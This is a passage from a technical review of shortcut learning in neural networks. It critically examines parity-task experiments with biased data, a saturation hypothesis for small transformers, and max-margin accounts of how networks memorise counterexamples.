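Neither paper proves anything about deep networks. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers networks with one hidden layer, and they expect it to be difficult to extend to more layers. Qiu and colleagues' lemmas cover a similar network and rely on assumptions about its state at the start of each phase. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, deeper networks behaved much like the single-hidden-layer one, but the data were Boolean strings with one clean rule and one clean shortcut.

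Both theories' reliance on new data is a more serious limitation. They use gradients averaged over the whole distribution, and LaBonte and Muthukumar note that reusing examples would require different techniques. With a fixed training set, a network can memorise the counterexamples before it learns the rule.

When Qiu and colleagues repeated some experiments with fixed datasets, the delay often became permanent. With 20,000 strings of 20 inputs, about 2% of all possible strings, many networks never came close to learning the parity rule. The outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. With 40,000 strings, a shortcut share above 0.9 significantly reduced final performance.

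Shortcuts nearly as complex as the rule also did lasting damage. In one test, the researchers trained networks on 60,000 strings with a 10-term staircase as the shortcut and a 14-term staircase as the rule. Accuracy on balanced test strings was 88% when the shortcut carried no information in training and 78% when r was 0.9. In another test, the rule was to tell cats from dogs, and each picture was paired with a picture of a truck or a car, which served as the shortcut. Accuracy fell from 85% to 69% at r = 0.95.

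On pairs of images like these, networks pretrained on other images were much less sensitive to r and to the shortcut's difficulty than networks that started from random weights. On Waterbirds, networks that started from random weights failed to learn the birds at all. A pretrained network can already extract much of what the rule needs. It may therefore have completed most of the slow growth from a tiny starting weight, which takes up most of the crossing time in the XOR model, before training on the biased data begins.

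## When a stronger bias helps: the shortcut saturation experiments

In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, a stronger shortcut made networks learn the robust rule later or, with a fixed training set, sometimes not at all. Chou and Hoang found the opposite in small transformers. Two-layer networks that never learned the rule from balanced data usually learned it when 90% of the training examples fitted the shortcut.

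### The task and the success rates

Each input is a sequence of five integers from 0 to 19, and the label is the parity of their sum (whether it is odd or even). The shortcut is the parity of the largest integer in the main task and the parity of the first integer in a second version. Chou and Hoang trained each network on a fixed set of 16,384 sequences for 15,000 epochs (passes through the data) and repeated every setting with 30 random seeds. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy on a held-out set of counterexamples reached 100% at any logged epoch.

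The networks had one or two layers, with one or two attention heads in each. An attention head computes how much each position in the sequence draws on every other position. These are the shares of successful runs:

| Network | Largest integer, r = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | First integer, r = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33% | 7% | 0% | 3% | 23% | 7% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10% | 10% | 3% | 3% | 33% | 3% |
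| 2 layers, 1 head | 10% | 27% | 53% | 0% | 53% | 67% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0% | 43% | 77% | 0% | 67% | 77% |

Two-layer networks succeed more often as r rises in both versions. One-layer, one-head networks succeed less often as r rises when the shortcut is the largest integer, and do best at r = 0.7 when it is the first integer. The training set contains about 1,640 counterexamples at r = 0.9 and 8,190 at r = 0.5, so the two-layer networks did better with a fifth as many counterexamples. The difference between 0 and 23 successes in 30 runs is far too large to be due to chance, although 0 in 30 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

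### The saturation hypothesis

Chou and Hoang attribute the result to saturation. At high r, a network quickly forms a circuit (a set of components that together carry out one computation) for the shortcut. The circuit soon fits the shortcut-consistent examples so well that their gradients vanish. The counterexamples, which the network still gets wrong, then supply most of the gradient, which reorganises the circuit until it computes the parity of the sum. On this view, a one-layer network lacks the capacity for both computations and keeps using the shortcut. At r = 0.5 no shortcut circuit forms, so nothing saturates and neither group's gradient comes to dominate.

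The accuracy curves at r = 0.9 have two phases, as the hypothesis predicts. By the first logged epoch, accuracy was nearly perfect on shortcut-consistent sequences, and it then fell towards zero on counterexamples. In one-layer networks, accuracy on counterexamples stayed near zero in almost every run. One run with two heads reached 99.95% near epoch 2,400 but then fell back to 3%. In the two-layer runs that succeeded, accuracy on counterexamples began to rise after a few hundred to over 10,000 epochs, while accuracy on the other sequences stayed high. But the curves would look like this under any explanation in which the network learns the shortcut first and the rule later, so they don't show what drives the second phase.

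### Do the gradients vanish?

To support the hypothesis, Chou and Hoang divided the length of the counterexamples' mean gradient by that of the shortcut-consistent examples. They took a large ratio as evidence that the shortcut-consistent examples had stopped contributing. But in any network that has stopped changing, the two groups' total gradients cancel, and this alone makes the ratio r/(1 − r).

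| Network | r | Ratio under gradient balance | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.5 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.7 | 2.33 | 2.37 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.9 | 9 | 8.84 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 0.9 | 9 | 10.6 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.9 | 9 | 16.8 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 0.9 | 9 | 26.7 |

The one-layer, one-head ratios nearly equal the balance values, so they are not evidence that any gradient vanished. Chou and Hoang note that the group proportions alone predict a ratio of 9, and they treat this as a floor. They attribute the excess over this floor in two-layer networks to the reorganisation, which in their view shrinks the shortcut-consistent gradient further.

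Only this excess could support saturation, and it is weak evidence. The ratio varies widely between runs. In networks with two layers and one head, a few very high values pull up the mean, and the median is 12.1. Chou and Hoang also measured the gradients on held-out sequences, so memorising the training counterexamples could push the ratio above 9 without any progress in learning the rule. And once a network has learned the rule, both gradients are small, so their ratio is little help in identifying what caused the learning.

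The angle between the two gradients is also inconclusive. In one-layer, one-head networks at r = 0.9, the cosine of −0.978 is again what we would expect from balance. Chou and Hoang consider the conflict between the groups resolved once the cosine rises above −0.1. In two-layer networks at r = 0.5, the conflict resolved but almost all runs still failed, so they attribute the failure to the lack of a dominant gradient rather than to conflict. In discussing their other tasks, however, they write that the conflict persists when the shortcut is uninformative.

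A direct test would change the gradients during training, for example by limiting the counterexamples' share, and then count the successes. Chou and Hoang did not run such a test.

### What the attention heads do

The experiments measured the rank correlation between an integer's size and how strongly an attention head attends to it. A head that picks out the largest integer has a value near 1. In two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9, this correlation peaked at 0.98 and fell to 0.68 by the end of training. In one-layer, one-head networks, it peaked at 0.99 and ended at 0.97. Two-layer, two-head networks trained on balanced data peaked at only 0.30, which suggests that they never formed a strong shortcut circuit.

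The share of attention on the largest integer follows the same pattern. Among two-layer, two-head runs at r = 0.9, it averaged 22% by the end of successful runs and 62% by the end of the others. In one-layer, one-head runs it was 99%. The parity of the sum depends equally on all five integers, so a network that computes it does not need to attend more to the largest. These figures come from a single test sequence for each kind of example. Chou and Hoang did not force attention away from the largest integer to see whether the network would then learn the rule, and they point out that the figures show only an association.

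Another measure counts *robust* heads. A head is robust if switching it off lowers accuracy on both kinds of sequence and if its activations on one kind also work on the other. At the moment of success, 96% to 100% of the heads in two-layer networks were robust. This is partly automatic, because once accuracy is 100% on both kinds, switching off a head can only lower it or leave it unchanged. A robust head doesn't guarantee success. At r = 0.5, 23 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs formed one at some point, and none of them succeeded.

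At r = 0.9, the first robust head appeared after 960 epochs on average in networks with two heads per layer and after 3,226 epochs in those with one. Chou and Hoang suggest that one head learns the shortcut, which concentrates the counterexamples' gradient on the other. But two-head networks have twice as many heads that could become robust, and in both cases the standard deviation is larger than the average.

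Switching off attention in trained networks shows what they rely on. In the first-integer task at r = 0.9, switching it off raised accuracy on counterexamples by 42 percentage points in one-layer, one-head networks that still used the shortcut. In successful two-layer, two-head networks, it lowered accuracy by 28 points on average. These results show what attention does after training, but not what caused the change during training.

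### Success without saturation

Chou and Hoang's three-way tasks give stronger evidence against saturation. Here the label is the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, and the shortcut is the remainder of the first or the largest integer. An uninformative shortcut now matches the label a third of the time, so r = 0.33 takes the place of r = 0.5. With the first integer as the shortcut, two-layer, two-head networks gave these results:

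| r | Successful runs | Best shortcut-only probability for the class it indicates | For each other class | Ratio under gradient balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 93% | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.18 |
| 0.33 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |

Chou and Hoang conclude that the outcome depends on how far r is from chance, in either direction, and suggest that away from chance, the gradient of one group eventually collapses. But these shortcuts are too weak to saturate. At r = 0.5, a network that uses only the shortcut gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 on shortcut-consistent examples and 0.25 on counterexamples, so the residuals are 0.5 and 0.75. Gradient balance predicts a ratio of 1, the same as in the balanced odd-or-even task. Every two-layer, two-head run failed on that task, but 90% of the runs succeeded here.

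At r = 0.15 the shortcut mostly indicates what the label is not, and the residuals, 0.85 and 0.575, are again far from zero. A network could still shrink its training gradients by memorising examples, but it could also do that at r = 0.33, where no run succeeded.

### A rival explanation: the shortcut is part of the rule

The largest integer and the first integer are both terms of the sum, so a network that learns to use the parity of either one has learned something it needs for the parity of the sum of all five. The bias may help by providing an easy first step towards a rule that otherwise has none. This explanation is this report's inference, not Chou and Hoang's.

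Write s = +1 for an even integer and s = −1 for an odd one. The label, with +1 for an even sum, is then

$$y = s_1 s_2 s_3 s_4 s_5.$$

When all sequences are equally likely, this is an ordinary five-input parity, so learning part of it doesn't improve the network's predictions. When the first integer is the shortcut, its correlation with the label is

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,s_1] = r - (1-r) = 2r-1,$$

which is 0 at r = 0.5 and 0.8 at r = 0.9. In the largest-integer task, every position carries some signal, because each integer is the largest about a fifth of the time. If the sequences are otherwise random, each s has a correlation of about (2r − 1)/5 with the label, or 0.16 at r = 0.9.

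Once the network knows s₁, it only has to learn the product of the other four signs. In terms of leap complexity, the largest jump falls from five inputs to four, which by itself would hardly explain a rise from 0% to 77%. Learning which numbers are odd and which are even probably matters more. A transformer receives each integer as a token, a symbol whose numerical properties it has to learn. It must find which ten of the 20 tokens are odd, out of 184,756 possible choices.

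In biased data, a single integer carries information about which integers are odd and which are even, whereas in balanced data only a complete sequence does. A transformer uses the same table of token vectors at every position, so once it has learned from the first position that 7 is odd, it can use this wherever 7 appears. It then has to combine five signs that it can already compute.

One of Chou and Hoang's measurements supports this. They measured how well the information a head passes on separates odd from even integers, on a scale where the maximum is 0.867. In two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9, the value was 0.80 when attention to large integers peaked, so the networks had learned most of the odd–even distinction while they were using the shortcut. The value rose to 0.864 by the time they succeeded. In the balanced networks it was 0.29. However, the measure depends on a probe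 fitted to each network, so a low value could also mean that the probe was poor.

The explanation also fits the three-way results. The first integer's remainder gives about 0.13 bits of information about the label at r = 0.15, 0.08 bits at r = 0.5 and none at r = 1/3. Sorting tokens by their remainders helps the network predict the label whether the shortcut indicates the right class or helps to rule out a class.

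Chou and Hoang also tried an easier version of the largest-integer task, with integers from 0 to 10. All ten two-layer, two-head runs succeeded at each of r = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so a network doesn't need shortcut saturation to learn the parity of a sum. There are only 462 ways to choose which five of the 11 tokens are odd, so the networks may have found the division between odd and even tokens without help from a bias. Chou and Hoang suggest that an easier task needs less capacity. Their interpretation is compatible with the rival explanation but doesn't show that saturation helps in the harder task.

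### Learning parities from biased data

Theoretical work has established that an input bias can make parities much easier to learn. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, consider strings of d bits in which each bit is +1 with probability p, so that its mean is μ = 2p − 1. If the label is the parity of k of these bits, the covariance of each relevant bit with the label is

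$$\mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2),$$

while that of an irrelevant bit is zero. For a 20-bit parity with p = 0.95, the covariance is 0.026, which an average over a few thousand strings can detect. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* describes the same effect as turning a parity into a staircase. That paper (2023) measures each input from its mean, z = x − μ, and the product of the x's then contains terms with one z, terms with two, and so on.

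The theorem that comes closest to Chou and Hoang's setting is in Daniely and Malach's *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020). Half of their strings are random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all equal, and because k is odd, each of them equals the parity. Over the whole dataset, every relevant bit agrees with the label 75% of the time, so each one is a shortcut with r = 0.75 as well as a factor of the rule. Daniely and Malach prove that a two-layer network can learn this parity with gradient descent. The first gradient step separates the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones.

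The bias doesn't have to be designed for the particular rule. In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) give each bit its own random mean between −η and η. They prove that, for any function of k bits, each relevant bit is then likely to correlate directly with the label, and that this correlation scales as η^(k−1) in the worst case. If η and k stay fixed, about d² examples are enough to learn the function, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof covers training one layer at a time, but they also ran experiments training both layers together. In these, learning stalled on long plateaus when the 50-bit strings were unbiased, and the plateaus gradually disappeared as the bias increased.

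These results don't cover Chou and Hoang's tasks exactly. In the theorems, every relevant bit has a signal, whereas the first-integer shortcut gives a signal to only one position. Yet two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 77% of runs at r = 0.9 with either shortcut. This suggests that the token table, which all positions share, matters more than having a signal at every position.

Training only on biased data can also fail. In Cornacchia and Mossel's experiments, networks trained only on strongly biased strings reached zero training loss but still made errors on unbiased ones, because their training data contained almost no strings with similar numbers of +1s and −1s. Training on biased strings first and unbiased ones afterwards solved the problem. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, prove that the order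 can matter. In their setting, a network trained on the easier, sparse inputs first can learn parities that networks trained on the same mixture in random order cannot learn in the same number of steps. Chou and Hoang didn't order their data, so their networks benefited only from the mixture.

Transformers that add many integers show a similar dependence on easy examples. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sums modulo q, the remainder after division by q. With random inputs, the networks learned essentially nothing. When the researchers mixed in sequences made up mostly of zeros, over 90% of the same architecture's answers fell within 0.005q of the correct one. It learned sums with few nonzero terms before sums with many. For a sum with one nonzero term, the network only has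 to copy that term, much as the first-integer shortcut only requires it to read one integer.

The easy signal can also come from the labels. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, left the inputs unchanged but replaced some labels with the remainder for a larger modulus. This remainder is easier to learn because the sum wraps around less often. For sums of 64 integers modulo 974,269, with 100,000 training examples, their method got 97.0% of answers within 5% of the modulus, compared with 9.5% for Saxena and colleagues' method. As in Chou and Hoang's tasks, an easier problem that shares part of its computation with the rule helped networks learn the rule, although the larger modulus isn't a shortcut in the sense used here.

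### Shortcuts that share nothing with the rule

If a shortcut helps because it overlaps with the rule, a shortcut with no overlap shouldn't help. Consistent with this, Qiu and colleagues found that when the shortcut and the rule depended on separate inputs, a stronger bias only delayed learning of the rule. The shortcut in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task is also a separate bit, and they prove that it suppresses the rule. But both studies used feedforward networks and fresh data, so overlap isn't the only difference from Chou and Hoang's experiments.

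Repeating a small, fixed dataset can speed up learning. Paren trained small Transformers for 10,000 steps on the parity of nine bits hidden among 18. With 8,000 training examples, test accuracy was 76%. With 80,000, accuracy stayed near 50% even on the training data. The network learned the larger dataset perfectly when given ten times as many steps, so the extra variety had only slowed learning. Chou and Hoang also repeated their data, training their networks on each of 16,384 sequences up to 15,000 times.

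In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of speed-up to the relative growth of a network's layers. Chance patterns in a small dataset make the output layer grow sooner, and a larger output layer speeds up learning in the layer below. Even training on a small dataset with random labels gave a comparable speed-up. A third possible explanation for Chou and Hoang's result is therefore that learning any shortcut may help by enlarging the right weights, whether or not the shortcut is part of the rule. The delays that Qiu and colleagues measured are evidence against this, but they didn't test transformers on a small repeated dataset.

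Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of biased inputs alone by generating fresh strings whose bits had the same small biases as a finite sample. This sped up learning only modestly unless the sample had fewer than 32 strings. The result is limited evidence against the overlap explanation because the signal from these biases is so small. The bias of a bit in a sample of 32 is typically about 0.18, and for their six-bit parity the signal depends on the product of five such biases, which is about 0.0002. The correlations in Chou and Hoang's tasks at r = 0.9 are much larger, at 0.16 and 0.8.

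Adding a shortcut token that isn't part of the sum would better distinguish saturation from overlap, because only saturation would still predict a benefit.

### Unstable successes and the effect of depth

The success rates overstate how often networks ended training with the rule. With weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs at r = 0.9 reached 100% accuracy on counterexamples in the largest-integer task. Fifteen of them later went almost all the way back to the shortcut, so only six, or 20% of all runs, kept the rule. Some networks also regressed at the lower weight decay. Besides explaining how networks find the rule, a full account would therefore need to explain why some keep it and others lose it.

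The role of depth is also unclear. One-layer, one-head networks at r = 0.9 learned to distinguish odd from even fairly well (0.74 on the measure above), but none learned the rule. Perhaps a single head cannot spread its attention over all five integers without losing the shortcut, while a larger network can keep the shortcut as it learns the rule. This is close to Chou and Hoang's view of capacity, and the overlap explanation also requires a similar assumption.

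But more capacity did not always help. When the label was the sum's remainder after division by 3 and the shortcut was the largest integer's remainder, the success rates were:

| Network | r = 0.15 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 27% | 7% | 50% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 27% | 3% | 17% |

The smallest network did best at r = 0.5. This was also true at the higher weight decay, where it succeeded in 11 of 30 runs and no two-layer network succeeded more than once. Chou and Hoang don't explain this reversal, and neither does overlap between the shortcut and the rule. Neither account explains why, in the original task with balanced data, a third of the one-layer, one-head runs found the rule and none of the two-layer, two-head runs did.

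## Memorising the exceptions instead of learning the rule

Some of Chou and Hoang's networks learned the rule while training on the same counterexamples thousands of times. But repetition also lets a network memorise the counterexamples, and the loss then falls almost to zero without the rule.

The linear model discussed above with spectral decoupling is a simple case of this memorisation. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples at r = 0.9, each with the shortcut, the rule and 298 inputs of random noise. After 50,000 passes, the model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its accuracy stayed below 40% on the test data with the shortcut reversed.

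On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut held and about 30% of the time when it didn't. Yet its loss on the training counterexamples had also approached zero, so it must have used the noise to fit them. A single weight on the rule's input would have classified everything correctly.

### Maximum-margin bias

Many linear classifiers fit such data perfectly. Of these, gradient descent with logistic loss eventually approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier, which can also be defined as the one with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

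$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

This maximum-margin bias can favour the shortcut because memorising a few examples takes very little weight when there are many noise inputs.

Suppose there are n = 1,000 examples, k = 50 of them counterexamples, with a shortcut of size B = 10 and d = 10,000 noise inputs of variance 1. Each example's noise vector then has a squared length of about d, and different vectors are nearly at right angles. Raising one example's margin by c through its own noise therefore adds only c²/d to the squared norm. Compare three ways to fit the data:

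1. **The rule alone.** A weight of 1 gives every example a margin of 1. The squared norm is 1.
2. **The rule plus noise.** A smaller weight on the rule leaves every example short of the required margin, and noise makes up the difference for all 1,000. The best mixture has a squared norm of n/(n + d), or 0.091.
3. **The shortcut plus noise.** A weight of 1/10 on the shortcut gives margins of 1 on 950 examples and −1 on 50. Noise has to raise only those 50, by 2 each. The squared norm is 1/B² + 4k/d = 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03.

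The shortcut wins because only the counterexamples need memorising. A mixture of all three can do slightly better. If the rule supplies a share a of the margin on shortcut-consistent examples and the shortcut supplies the rest, the squared norm is

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{4k}{d}+\frac{1}{B^2},$$

which is smallest at a = κ/(1 + κ). Here that is about 3%.

Puli and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes this precise. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that the shortcut contributes more than the rule to the max-margin classifier's output, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), whenever

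$$n > N_0, \qquad 0<k<\frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1 k\log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}.$$

Accuracy on new counterexamples is then at most 50%. The proof builds a classifier like the third one above, whose noise weights are a scaled sum of the counterexamples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. These weights add an amount proportional to d on each of those counterexamples, but only chance overlaps, which grow with √d, on other examples. The proof shows that every classifier that relies on the rule at least as much as on the shortcut has a larger norm.

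The theorem doesn't cover the experiment that motivated it. With the constants in the proof, C₁ is over five million, so 1,000 examples with 100 counterexamples would need more than four billion inputs. Constants in proofs are often larger than necessary, but the estimate above supports the same conclusion. For k = 100 and d = 300, it gives a κ of 1.34, and the rule would supply 57% of the margin. The estimate ignores overlaps between noise vectors, which make memorising even harder.

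So at these sizes the max-margin classifier should rely more on the rule, and maximum-margin bias alone doesn't explain the failure. Training may still have been far from that classifier after 50,000 passes. With 10 counterexamples instead of 100, the estimate for the rule is only 13%, and the bias would matter.

A corollary extends the theorem to models with fewer inputs than examples. Its proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/log n as the dataset size n grows.

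### Losses that favour equal margins

The rule can give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that if there are more examples than inputs, any linear classifier with equal margins on all the training data uses only the rule. They therefore propose *margin control*, a family of losses that start to rise again once a margin passes some threshold:

- **Damping** multiplies the margin m by 1/(1 + e^(m/T)) before computing the logistic loss. The result peaks at 0.278T, when m is about 1.28T. (The paper puts the best margin at 0.278T, but that is the height of the peak.)
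- **Stitching** uses the ordinary loss up to a threshold u and its mirror image beyond it.
- **A log penalty** adds λ log(1 + f(x)²) to the ordinary loss.
- **A squared penalty** adds λf(x)², as spectral decoupling does.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on three datasets. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy with settings and a stopping point chosen using group labels, and the second is the accuracy with those chosen using only class labels.

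| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Damping | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
| Stitching | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |
| Log penalty | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| Squared penalty | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |

Every version beat ordinary training, though each figure is an average of only two runs. The losses also had separate constants for each class, so the same doubt applies here as to the CelebA result for spectral decoupling.

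The theorem about equal margins doesn't apply to these networks either, because they had more parameters than training examples. Such a network can have equal margins and still memorise. In the example with 10,000 noise inputs, the shortcut plus noise also gives every example a margin of about 1. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that other preferences, such as weight decay, must then determine which equal-margin solution the network learns.

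### Larger models and smaller minorities

The idea that networks memorise counterexamples predates this theorem. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested how this memorisation depends on model size. They weighted the loss so that every group counted equally, then varied the width of a ResNet trained on CelebA. In the group with the highest error, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of training examples and 25.6% of test examples. The widest networks made no training errors but misclassified over 60% of the worst group at test, even though their average test error was lower than the narrowest network's.

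On Waterbirds, linear classifiers trained on random combinations of a pretrained network's features had their lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, when they used only 90 combinations. Classifiers large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many examples each strategy leaves to memorise. In one of their synthetic datasets, with 3,000 examples and r = 0.9, the shortcut was almost free of noise but the rule was noisy. A model that used the rule as well as possible would still misclassify about 16% of examples, leaving 480 to memorise, while the shortcut would leave only the 300 counterexamples. At r = 0.5 the shortcut would leave 1,500, and larger models did better than small ones. Larger size also stopped being harmful when the shortcut was replaced with noise.

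They prove a version of this for a linear model. If at least 2,000 in every 2,001 examples fit the shortcut and there are enough noise inputs, the max-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. Their theorem requires a noisy rule, while Puli and colleagues' allows a perfect one.

The counting argument also explains why discarding data can help. Sagawa and colleagues removed examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Giving rare examples more weight cannot change the max-margin classifier, which depends only on which examples are present. Removing shortcut-consistent examples can change it, because this reduces the memorisation needed to fit the data with the rule, relative to the shortcut.

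### Two causes that do not need a noisy rule

Nagarajan and colleagues separate a geometric cause from a statistical one. The geometric cause is that fitting more examples with the rule takes larger weights, as they measured on handwritten digits. Let W_all be the smallest norm with which the rule alone can fit the whole training set, and W_min the smallest with which it can fit the counterexamples. With a shortcut of size 1, the max-margin classifier's shortcut weight satisfies

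$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{W_{\min}}{W_{\text{all}}}} \;\le\; w_{\text{shortcut}} \;\le\; \frac{W_{\text{all}}}{W_{\min}}-1.$$

If W_min is 4% of W_all, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a margin of 1 negative. If the two norms are equal, the upper bound is zero and the classifier ignores the shortcut. But a nonzero weight doesn't always cause errors, and Puli and colleagues give an example that reaches 100% test accuracy.

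The statistical cause is slow training. In the two-input model, the shortcut's share of the output shrinks to zero only at the rate 1/log t, where t is training time. At r = 0.95, the rule's weight takes about 5.7 million units of time to become ten times as large as the shortcut's.

To isolate the statistical cause, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with a matching shortcut and one with a conflicting shortcut. They duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicates change the average gradient but not the geometry, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the shortcut, both on digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Memorisation is therefore not the only reason a network with a low training loss may depend on a shortcut.

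### Taking the noise away

If memorisation keeps a network from learning the rule, removing the means to memorise should let it learn the rule. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a model with and without noise inputs on synthetic data, with r = 0.9 and a shortcut five times as large as the rule. Without noise inputs, the model first learned the shortcut, then shifted to the rule and classified new counterexamples correctly. With noise inputs, its training loss also reached zero, but it kept using the shortcut and failed on new counterexamples.

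This is the most direct evidence for the memorisation account, since both models had the same shortcut and the same rule. But the task was very simple, and the accompanying theorem's condition is too weak. With r fixed, it requires only that the number of noise inputs be much larger than log n, which allows far fewer inputs than examples. A linear classifier with so few inputs can't fit all its training data and still get a fixed share of similar new data wrong, as a classifier that follows the shortcut would. The number of noise inputs must instead grow roughly in proportion to the number of counterexamples.

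The strength of the noise inputs also affects how much of the rule a model learns. In a regression task with slightly wrong labels, Bayat and colleagues found that a model with very weak noise inputs learned the true function and used the noise only to fit the label errors. When the noise inputs were ten times stronger, the model learned only part of the function.

On Waterbirds, a network's prediction for a training image was estimated to depend more on having trained on that image if it was a counterexample. A proposed remedy, *memorization-aware training*, uses networks that haven't seen an image to predict its label, and adjusts the loss so that images they get wrong count for more. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. The adjustment also gives counterexamples more influence, so the gains may not come from reduced memorisation.

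### Looking for memorised photographs

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a ResNet-50 that fit the counterexamples in Waterbirds. For each group of images, they zeroed the one to three channels (sets of weights that they call neurons) with the largest gradients. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points on the rare groups and by at most 2.15 points on the common ones. Accuracy on test images from the rare groups stayed relatively stable, as we would expect if those channels stored details of particular training images.

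But this network had memorised less than the paper suggests. It correctly classified 88 of the 184 training images of landbirds over water (47.83%) and 39 of the 56 of waterbirds over land (69.64%). A change of 11.96 points for landbirds over water is 22 images. Predictions with small margins are also easier to flip, whether or not the network memorised them. The same doubt applies to *FairDropout* (2025), which reports that removing fewer neurons is enough to change predictions on rare-group examples.

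You et al. then trained networks to produce similar internal features with and without the most critical 0.01% of neurons. This raised worst-group accuracy by 16.87 points on Waterbirds and 10.77 points on CelebA with a ResNet-50. The method also changed the loss and used the highest-loss examples to find the critical neurons, so disrupting memorisation is only one possible reason for the gain.

Fazla and Hashemi use an estimate of memorisation to choose training data. They train one network to favour the shortcut and a second to learn what the first misses, and record each example's average loss in both. Examples with a high loss in the first network are likely counterexamples, so they select these first. They choose the rest according to the second network's losses.

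Ordinary training on the selected 10% raised worst-group accuracy from 81.15% to 91.91% on Waterbirds and from 56.61% to 83.37% on Colored MNIST. Balance could account for the whole gain on Waterbirds. A tenth of that dataset is about 480 images, so a selection containing all 240 counterexamples would be half counterexamples, and training on a random but group-balanced tenth gave a slightly higher accuracy of 92.67%. On Colored MNIST, a random group-balanced tenth reached only 71.68%, so the choice of examples seems to matter there.

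### Can shortcuts dominate without large margins?

A strong penalty on margins makes logistic loss behave like square loss. Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts can still dominate under square loss, but their theory assumes unlimited data, so it does not cover memorisation.

In their model with four clusters at right angles, two large and two small, and a variance of 0.1 within each cluster, the final weights given earlier (0.83 and 0.20) lead to about 98% accuracy on the large clusters and 70% on the small ones. Equal weights would give 94% on both.

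This result and Puli and colleagues' theorem rest on different assumptions. Puli and colleagues' data contain an input that equals the label exactly, so with unlimited data, square loss would put a weight of 1 on that input and 0 on everything else. In Lim and colleagues' model, every direction is noisy, so no classifier can give all examples equal margins. The model's centres are also at right angles, so a waterbird on water has no average feature in common with a waterbird on land.

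We can see how much the noise matters by adding it to the rule and the shortcut in Puli and colleagues' data, keeping r = 0.9 and B = 10. This is what square loss gives with unlimited data:

| Variance of the added noise | Rule's contribution | Shortcut's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

When the rule is noisy, the shortcut adds information that improves predictions on data like the training set. Equalising margins can't remove this advantage. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off between test loss and reliance on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues' theorem explains why a shortcut may dominate even when the rule is perfect and the shortcut adds no information, if the exceptions are easy to memorise.

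Lim and colleagues' proof also concerns an infinitely strong penalty. In their two-dimensional test, the boundary approached the square-loss boundary at a penalty strength of 1.0, but moderate penalties may have a different effect on real images.

### Fresh data, fewer parameters and regularisation

Fresh data should help a lot if memorisation is the obstacle, as it did for Qiu and colleagues' parity networks. It would make no difference in Lim and colleagues' model, because the preference for large clusters exists even with unlimited data. Bayat and colleagues didn't repeat their comparison with fresh examples.

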